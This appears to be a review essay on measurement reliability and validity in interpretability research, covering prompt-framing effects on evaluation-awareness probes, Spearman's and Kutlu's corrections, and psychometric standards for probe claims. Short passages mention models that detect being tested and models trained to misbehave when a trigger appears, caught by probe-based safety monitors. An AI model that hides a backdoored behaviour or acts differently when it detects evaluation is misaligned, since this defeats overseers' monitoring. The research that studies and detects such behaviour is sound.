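Larger models have more layers to pick the best from, which gives them an advantage by chance. When Noël subtracted this advantage, the correlation that Chaudhary and colleagues reported between model size and score fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. This is a mild test, because Noël did not have the data to apply the stricter control with reversed signs. Two of the released score files also seem to have their rows and columns swapped, and the sign of one published relationship with size depends on whether they do. Noël takes no position on which arrangement Chaudhary and colleagues intended.

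Manek also reported that the best layer for detecting tests moves from late in small models to early in large ones, but the evidence for this claim is weaker. In Qwen2.5, the best layer was 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter model and 3% of the way through the 32-billion-parameter model. When Noël resampled the scoring prompts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%, because many layers score almost equally well. A typical error of 26% is too small to explain a shift from 97% to 3%, but a few models with larger errors could produce an apparent trend. Noël concludes that the shift may be real but that this method can't establish it.

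Noël also attributes the two studies' disagreement about model size to their prompts, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The range from −0.988 to +0.939 includes almost every possible correlation, so the published values were nearly certain to fall within it. Both studies appear to have built their directions from the same 203 contrasting questions, published by Jord Nguyen and colleagues in 2025, though they may have presented the questions in different formats. Their main analyses had no models in common, which alone could explain the disagreement.

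The main design covers only four models from one family, so its estimate of the variance between models is very imprecise. Noël repeated the experiment with six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The coefficient, calculated the same way for each family, was 0.012 for Qwen2.5, 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.263 for OLMo-2. In all three families, the model-by-framing interaction was larger than the variance between models, and both signs of the correlation with size appeared. In OLMo-2, however, 83% of the pairs gave a positive correlation, so the sign there was far from arbitrary. These results give fairly good support to the finding that one pair of framings is not enough, but the figure of 0.018 applies to one family and one set of framings.

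### Spearman's correction for attenuation

Measurement error can also make two things look less related than they are. Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how to estimate the correlation that perfectly reliable measurements would have given. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, states the formula as

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

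The denominator has the same form as the ceiling that Chen and Bonner calculated for comparisons between networks and brains.

*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) corrects for measurement error in distances between images. The table of brain distances, averaged across people, had a split-half reliability of 0.578. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how averaging raises reliability, gives about 0.73 for the full data. An image model's distances correlated 0.390 with the brain distances. The model's reliability is 1, so the corrected correlation is 0.390/√0.73, or about 0.46. The main analysis expressed the same result as 51% of a noise ceiling, so the corrected figure depends somewhat on the method.

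Estimates of the noise ceiling can be wrong. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that existing methods underestimate the true ceiling in some settings, such as when the brain's response to the same stimulus differs between trials or people. Underestimating the ceiling makes a model look closer to the brain than it is.

Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true values. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* points out that related errors can raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it. The correction is also unstable when reliability is low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values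 ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72.

Researchers usually have to estimate the reliabilities too, and Moss shows that a common confidence interval for the corrected correlation ignores the uncertainty in those estimates. For an observed correlation of 0.60 between two five-item tests with reliabilities of 0.50, with each estimate based on 100 people, the lower limit is 0.95 for the common interval and 0.84 for Moss's. Correcting the correlation also doesn't improve the measurements themselves, and Schumacker notes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that their predictive power stays the same.

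### Separating caption noise from alignment

Kutlu's *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* extends this idea to linear CKA between image models and language models, the kind of comparison behind the Platonic representation hypothesis. These comparisons usually give the language model one caption per image. But a photograph of a park could be captioned "a man reading on a bench" or "a dog near some trees", and a language model will represent the two captions differently. Kutlu treats each caption's representation as the sum of a component shared by all captions of the scene and a deviation specific to that caption. The deviation is noise when the aim is to compare how the two models represent the scene.

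If B describes how the shared components vary between scenes and W describes how captions vary within a scene, then averaging r captions per scene gives a reliability factor of

A(r) = ‖B‖ / ‖B + W/r‖

The observed score is a product of three factors:

observed CKA = corrected CKA × A for images × A for text

The correction uses no square root because linear CKA is the square of the correlation when each representation has only one dimension. For example, the language model Pythia-6.9B had a text factor of 0.606 on COCO, a collection of photographs with captions. The image factor was 1 because the image model always saw the same file. Multiplying the corrected CKA of 0.672 by these two factors gives the observed score of 0.407.

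Researchers can estimate B from how representations of two captions of the same scene vary together, since the caption-specific parts cancel on average. They can estimate W from the differences between those captions. Kutlu uses Song and colleagues' correction throughout, so a small sample of scenes does not bias the estimates upward.

### Why Spearman–Brown understates the gain from averaging

The Spearman–Brown formula follows from dividing the error variance by the number of measurements. It describes a one-dimensional score, which true differences and error both move up or down. In a representation, however, differences between captions may lie along different directions from differences between scenes.

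Suppose scenes vary along one direction with a variance of 1, and the reliability factor for one caption is 0.50. If captions add noise along the same direction, the noise must also have a variance of 1. Averaging four captions cuts the noise variance to 1/4, so the reliability factor rises to 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.80, which matches the Spearman–Brown formula.

Now suppose all the noise lies along a second direction. To give the same factor of 0.50, its variance must be √3, because ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared variances, and 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.50. Averaging four captions again cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which makes its square 16 times smaller, so the factor rises to 1/√(1 + 3/16), or 0.92. Spearman–Brown would still predict 0.80, because it uses only the starting factor of 0.50 and doesn't account for the direction of the noise.

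Kutlu proves that the formula understates the gain unless the noise has the same pattern across directions as the differences between scenes. Captions probably don't meet that condition, because they also differ in word choice and sentence structure.

Kutlu tested the two predictions on 5,000 video clips with 20 captions each, comparing one image model, DINOv2-g, with 16 language models. The predictions used only two captions per clip. To check them, Kutlu averaged 6, 12 or 18 of the other captions and calculated linear CKA directly. The new method's average error was 0.003 to 0.004. Spearman–Brown predictions were about 0.01 too low, and the difference was statistically clear for 6 and 12 captions but not for 18.

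The 0.01 is small compared with observed scores of around 0.5 for many of these models, and it was within the tolerance of 0.03 that Kutlu had set in advance, so the old formula would have been adequate for many purposes here. The new method failed its test on COCO because the confidence intervals for its average errors extended past 0.03, although the averages themselves were only 0.009 to 0.014. Kutlu made the predictions on one half of the photographs and checked them on the other, so differences between the halves probably added to the error.

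Passing the test on video clips shows that two captions are enough to predict the effect of averaging more. The corrected score may still be an inaccurate measure of how the image and language models represent the scenes, because the test includes no known answer to check it against.

### Changed rankings and what "corrected" means

The table compares four language models with DINOv2-g. One of them, MiniLM-L6, has 22 million parameters and was trained to produce similar representations for sentences with similar meanings. The other three have about 7 billion parameters each.

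| Language model | Photographs: raw | Text factor | Corrected | Video clips: raw | Text factor | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 | 0.268 | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 | 0.171 | 0.350 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.283 | 0.439 | 0.642 | 0.139 | 0.295 | 0.524 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.190 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.075 | 0.240 | 0.350 |

MiniLM-L6 has by far the highest raw scores, but it loses its lead after correction because much of its advantage came from representing different captions of the same scene similarly. It falls below Pythia-6.9B, more clearly for video clips than for photographs. The corrected scores of MiniLM-L6 and Qwen2.5-7B are too close to rank the two models with confidence in either collection.

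The correction also changes the apparent effect of model size. As the Pythia models grew from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, raw scores fell from 0.438 to 0.407 on photographs and from 0.196 to 0.171 on video clips. Corrected scores rose slightly on photographs and stayed flat on video clips. Nearly all of the raw decline came from a fall in the text factor, so it mainly reflected the larger models' greater sensitivity to wording. Without the correction, the decline could have been mistaken for evidence against the Platonic hypothesis.

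Whether that sensitivity is error depends on the research question. A language model should distinguish "a man reading on a bench" from "a dog near some trees", so the raw score may be more relevant to a claim about how the model represents individual sentences.

Kutlu's factorisation assumes that captions of a scene are interchangeable, with deviations that are unrelated to each other. It also assumes that deviations in the captions are unrelated to those in the images. This second assumption certainly holds for the photographs, since each has only one version, but Kutlu did not test it directly for the video clips, where different sets of frames can represent the same clip.

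If most caption writers mention the man and ignore the trees, the correction treats that shared habit as part of the scene. A corrected score therefore measures alignment with the average caption people would write under particular instructions, rather than with the scene itself. Corrected scores from the two collections are not directly comparable, because the instructions differed.

Kutlu also shows that related errors can inflate CKA. The median CKA between pairs of language models was 0.574 when both read the same caption of each photograph. It fell to 0.193 when they read different captions of the same photographs, because details of a shared caption no longer appeared in both representations. Even when its assumptions are sound, a factorisation fails if the reliability factor is very small. In one middle layer of Pythia-160M, the raw CKA was 0.004 and the corrected value was 0.919,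 and Kutlu advises against interpreting the corrected value.

### When a correction is possible

Kutlu can correct the scores because caption noise lowers each model's score by a factor that can be estimated from a few extra captions. No single factor can correct the framing error in Noël's study, because that error changes which model scores highest. Spearman's formula would be useless with a reliability of only 0.018. Dividing a correlation of 0.60 by √0.018 gives about 4.5, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The only remedy is to collect new measurements with many more framings, and averaging them would still not remove any error that the framings share.

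Kutlu's correction covers only the variation between captions and, for the video clips, between sets of frames. It treats the choice of layer as fixed, although choosing layers by corrected instead of raw scores would have changed the layer for nine of the 16 language models. For BLOOM-7B1, a layer near the end had a corrected score of 0.650 on the photographs used for choosing layers, while the last layer had 0.556. That difference is nearly three times the range of corrected scores among the 11 models from outside the BLOOM family (0.638 to 0.672). A researcher would have to treat the layer as a facet, as Noël did with framings, to find out how much the corrected rankings depend on such choices.

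## Whether psychometric criteria suit neural networks

Reliability coefficients, multitrait-multimethod tables and corrections for measurement error come from research on people. Applying them to networks makes sense only if "this network represents tense" is the same kind of claim as "this person is anxious".

### The case for and the case against

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a questionnaire whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the questionnaire is only used to predict sweating, but it does if someone claims that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, scores also correlate with fellow students' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how much painful electric shocks impair thinking (0.55), but hardly at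 all with social class or career goals, a pattern more consistent with anxiety than with ambition.

Claims based on probes have the same structure. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on probing, part of a 2026 online framework for judging claims about the inner workings of networks, distinguishes the observation that a linear classifier identifies a property from a layer's activations with 85% accuracy from the conclusion that the model represents that property. Nobody observes the representation directly, and the accuracy could have other explanations, such as the probe picking up a correlated property.

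The case against applying psychometric criteria to neural networks begins with the access researchers have to networks, which psychologists don't have to people. Researchers can record every activation exactly, copy the network, delete a direction from one copy, and keep another as a perfect control. Psychologists rely on correlations largely because they can't do this. On this view, convergent and discriminant correlations are a substitute for experiments, and researchers who can run the experiments should do so instead.

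This is a good reason to give causal evidence more weight, but not to drop the criteria. Inferences from exact activations can still be unsound. In Noël's study of probes for evaluation awareness, the choice of prompts could reverse the apparent effect of model size, even though the activations contained no measurement noise. Cronbach and Meehl also wanted experiments, and considered a retest after an experimental intervention more powerful than an ordinary retest. They cited Porteus's finding that brain operations disrupted performance on a maze test but not on verbal tests.

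Scores from causal tests also have measurement problems. A much-studied example involves 26 attention heads in the small language model GPT-2 Small. Attention heads are parts of a Transformer that move information between words, and these 26 help the model finish sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Wang and colleagues found that these heads preserved 87% of the model's performance when average activations replaced everything else involved. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that the figure drops below 50% when the replacements come from other prompts. The replacement method is therefore a facet, just as the framing of a prompt is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) likewise treats causal tests as estimates of an average over a population of inputs and interventions.

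### Seeds as people or as occasions

Retraining with a new seed produces a different network, so it is more like testing a new person than retesting the same one. Barez and colleagues describe intermediate cases called forked runs, in which copies of a partly trained network continue training separately with different random noise. Copies that separate early may settle on quite different solutions, while copies that separate late tend to be close, in that any weighted average of their parameters performs about as well as the copies do. Comparing late forks is therefore closer to retesting one person.

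The choice matters for causal claims. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that models of differences between people don't justify causal conclusions about any one person. Those conclusions require a model of processes within that person. How to understand causes in models of differences between people remains contested. Weinberger claims that an unobserved variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within each subject, and Borsboom (2015) responds to this claim in *What is causal about individual differences?*

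Suppose that, among 50 networks trained from different random seeds, those from which tense is easiest to decode also write best. Both advantages might come from a favorable start to training, and deleting tense from any one network might not change its writing. A correlation across seeds cannot rule this out, but researchers can test it with an experiment on a single network, which gives them an advantage over psychologists.

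### The population behind a coefficient

Reliability depends on the population sampled, and for networks that population is often unclear. Language models come in families from a small number of developers, share much of their training text, and are chosen for studies because they are available. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) notes that selection also acts on models, since less successful ones soon become obsolete. A reliability coefficient estimated from four models of one family may therefore not generalize far beyond those four. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a pipeline that offers one safeguard: researchers register a prediction in advance and test it blind on held-out models.

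For a claim about one network, the relevant population is the inputs, plus the interventions if the test is causal. Random sampling is much easier here if researchers can say which inputs the claim covers.

Comparisons between models need a further condition, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Mechanistic Validity lists three levels. The measure must reflect the same construct in both models, a given change in the construct must change both scores equally, and both scores must have the same zero point. As a practical substitute, the framework recommends also scoring an untrained copy of each model. If two trained models score 0.78 and 0.31, and their untrained copies score 0.44 and 0.29, training added 0.34 to the first model's score and 0.02 to the second's. Subtracting the untrained scores adjusts the zero points but doesn't show that the units are equal, so the measure could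 still be more sensitive in the first model.

### Agreement between measures that share a bias

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a translation network and imagine data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. In these data, a neuron that responds to doctors looks exactly like one that responds to men. A probe, a similarity score and a steering experiment could all agree about the neuron, but their agreement would not be evidence for one interpretation over the other.

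Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science* uses the term "shared-bias convergence" for agreement between methods that comes from an assumption they share, such as linearity. It also warns against feeding one method's output into another. For example, if researchers steer along a direction that a probe found, the steering result is not independent of the probe's. The framework's remedy is Campbell and Fiske's comparison, in which different methods should agree more about one construct than a single method does about different constructs.

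Theory also affects how much agreement to expect. Cronbach and Meehl point out that high internal consistency can lower a test's validity if the theory doesn't call for it. Conversely, physicists use methods that don't overlap to measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, but they regard both results as temperatures because a theory connects them.

Neural network research has few theories of this kind. The best example in Mechanistic Validity is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and attends to whatever followed it. The theory makes four predictions that researchers can test separately: a particular attention pattern, a supporting head in an earlier layer, better predictions on repeated sequences, and an abrupt change in the loss during training.

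For probes, the framework lists seven relations that a represented property should have. One is decodability, which a successful probe establishes by definition. The others are use by the model, a basis in particular weights, consistency across layers, better results than on a control task, transfer to new text, and an effect when researchers alter the direction. According to the framework, good papers partly test one or two of these and typically leave four untested.

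Even a study that tested all seven would have only a general theory, because the same list applies to tense, truth and latitude. Predictions about the property itself are more informative. For instance, a probe that extracts only syntax should work equally well on nonsense words, but the syntax probes that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested performed worse on them. Researchers also have to agree on what the property includes. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, one psychologist counts only open assaults as aggressiveness, while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test is valid can convince the first that it is invalid. Researchers who disagree about whether recognising a word is part of knowing its part of speech can likewise draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

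### What three accounts demand of a probe

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a system of laws that connects it to other constructs and to observations. Successful predictions justify keeping an interpretation but never prove it correct. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden instead argue in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores.

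The two accounts can disagree about the same probe. Suppose that long sentences also have deeply nested grammar in all the available text. A probe that responds only to length could then match every prediction about nesting. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, researchers could keep interpreting the probe as a measure of nesting until a prediction failed. On the causal account, the probe was invalid from the start, although nobody could have known.

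Researchers can alter a network's activations and measure how the score changes, which seems to make the causal definition easier to apply to networks than to people. However, moving activations along a linear probe's own direction always changes its score, whatever that direction encodes. If researchers equate the attribute with the direction, the causal condition holds automatically and doesn't test validity. They need a way to vary the attribute that doesn't depend on the probe. For example, they could rewrite a sentence in another tense to test whether the score responds to tense in the input. To support a claim about the network's own state, they would need to compare networks known to differ in that state, such as models with and without a planted belief.

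In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account to the causal account for capabilities such as reasoning, because the causal account requires strong assumptions about what exists. That reason is weaker for internal states, because researchers can at least try to change them one at a time.

Neither account specifies what a network must do to represent something. Harding proposes three conditions:

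- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

The third condition helps explain errors. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb.

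A probe that succeeds on new inputs satisfies the information condition. Researchers test use by altering the activations so that probes become less certain of the property, then checking whether the network does its task worse. Because nobody knows how the later layers read the property, the alteration must increase the uncertainty of every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers, which might mean every small linear probe. It must also leave other properties unchanged, which is difficult when the same activations carry both the number of a noun and the structure of the sentence. Researchers test misrepresentation by changing or correcting the property as later layers read it. If the explanation of BERT's error is right, making "waltzes" register as a noun should lead BERT to accept the sentence.

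Harding doesn't offer the conditions as strictly necessary and sufficient. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has a nearly identical information condition but omits the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. It also rejects Harding's choice to define representation relative to a task, at least for a general theory.

| Account | What a tense probe needs | What counts against it |
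|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | Scores that behave as a stated theory of tense predicts | Predictions that fail repeatedly |
| Borsboom and colleagues | A real state that registers tense and causes the scores | Scores that respond to something else, such as "yesterday" |
| Harding | Success on new sentences, worse performance after removal of tense, and errors that correcting tense repairs | Removal of tense that leaves performance unchanged |

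The causal account concerns how the network's state affects the probe's score, whereas Harding's use condition concerns how that state affects the network's output. A probe could therefore validly measure a state that the network never uses, which Harding's conditions would not count as a representation. Tense may be such a state in the networks that encoded it without needing it for their task.

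### Standards proposed in 2026

Mechanistic Validity mainly addresses circuits, sets of components that together carry out a computation. It divides validity into five types (construct, internal, external, measurement and interpretive) and gives each claim a verdict. Five verdicts form a scale from Proposed through Causally suggestive, Mechanistically supported and Triangulated to Validated. The two verdicts outside the scale are Underdetermined, used when the evidence fits rival explanations about equally well, and Disconfirmed. A claim's weakest type of validity limits its verdict, so excellent causal evidence can't make up for an unreliable measure. A claim based on probing without controls or interventions stays at Proposed. An intervention can raise it to Causally suggestive, and adding control tasks and agreement with other methods can raise it to Mechanistically supported.

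Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask more narrowly that papers making causal claims disclose their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would establish the cause. For probing combined with removal, these include that the property sits in a small part of the activations, that removal deletes all of it, and that the change in behaviour reflects the property itself. Elazar and colleagues found that later layers of BERT recovered parts of speech after removal, which shows why the second assumption matters.

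Barez and colleagues list six standards specifically for probing. Besides the requirements in the table, they recommend using the simplest adequate probe and reporting results for every layer instead of only the best one.

| | Mechanistic Validity | Lin and Liu | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Random directions and untrained networks | None specified | Control tasks |
| Causal evidence | For any verdict above Proposed | For causal claims, with numbered assumptions | For claims that the model uses the property |
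| Repetition | Resampled prompts, then other templates, methods or seeds | None specified | Seeds and data splits |
| Disclosure | A result that would refute the claim, stated beforehand | How conclusions change if assumptions fail | That decoding does not establish use |

All three proposals hold that decoding a property with a probe does not show that the model uses it, but they differ on what it does show. Barez and colleagues accept that probing can establish that a property is encoded, while Mechanistic Validity accepts only that it can establish that the property is decodable. Mechanistic Validity also counts a probe's failure as evidence against representation, whereas Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent. Their warning is better founded, because a linear probe can miss information that a layer encodes nonlinearly, as Mechanistic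 Validity acknowledges elsewhere.

Repeating a probe with new seeds and data splits would not have exposed the framing problem that Noël found, and neither would resampling prompts from a single template. Mechanistic Validity illustrates the limits of single-template resampling with a hypothetical score of 0.87 on one template and 0.61 on a paraphrase. A confidence interval from the first template would not reveal this gap.

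The right standard also depends on the purpose. Barez and colleagues argue that a safety monitor needs only to detect a state, whether or not the probe's direction has a causal role. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A probe built from unrelated questions and answers identified the triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. For such a monitor, criterion validity under realistic conditions matters more than evidence that the model uses the probe's direction. Lie detectors later failed to transfer to new settings, which shows that each new setting needs its own test.

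### Costs and evidence for the standards

A study covering 12 layers, 5 probe seeds, 5 data splits and 9 pairs of prompt framings would need 2,700 probes for one network and another 2,700 for control tasks. This is feasible with small probes. Repeating the study on ten retrained networks would take 54,000 probes, but the main expense would be training the networks, which few organisations could afford for a large language model. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their broader framework for evaluating interpretability methods may be too expensive for large studies and that its thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis. Disclosing assumptions takes far fewer resources, though Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections devoted to this could become boilerplate.

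There is little evidence that the standards work. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* applies the framework to 13 claims and rates two as Validated, both within small artificial models, one as Triangulated, seven as Causally suggestive and three as Proposed. But the framework's page on verdicts gives two of the seven, circuits for comparing years and for suppressing copied words, as typical of the higher Mechanistically supported level. It uses a third of these seven claims, a circuit for completing descriptions of computer code, to illustrate the Underdetermined verdict. These three claims therefore have different verdicts on two pages of the same framework, which is a reliability problem by the framework's own criteria.

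Lin and Liu's evidence comes from audits of published papers. In the first, one coder examined ten deliberately chosen papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, and eight wholly or partly substituted a performance metric for such assumptions. Two coders then rated 30 papers. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a metric for them. Either 19 or 26 of the papers made this substitution, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements.

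Neither coder found a dedicated section in any of the 30 papers, but this adds little to the first audit because they had read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not appear. Lin and Liu take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an ambiguous coding rule would produce the same disagreement.

In a stronger test, several independent raters would judge the same claims about networks with known, planted mechanisms. Reliable standards should lead the raters to similar ratings, and valid standards should lead them to rate true claims higher than false ones. Neither the case studies nor the audits test this.
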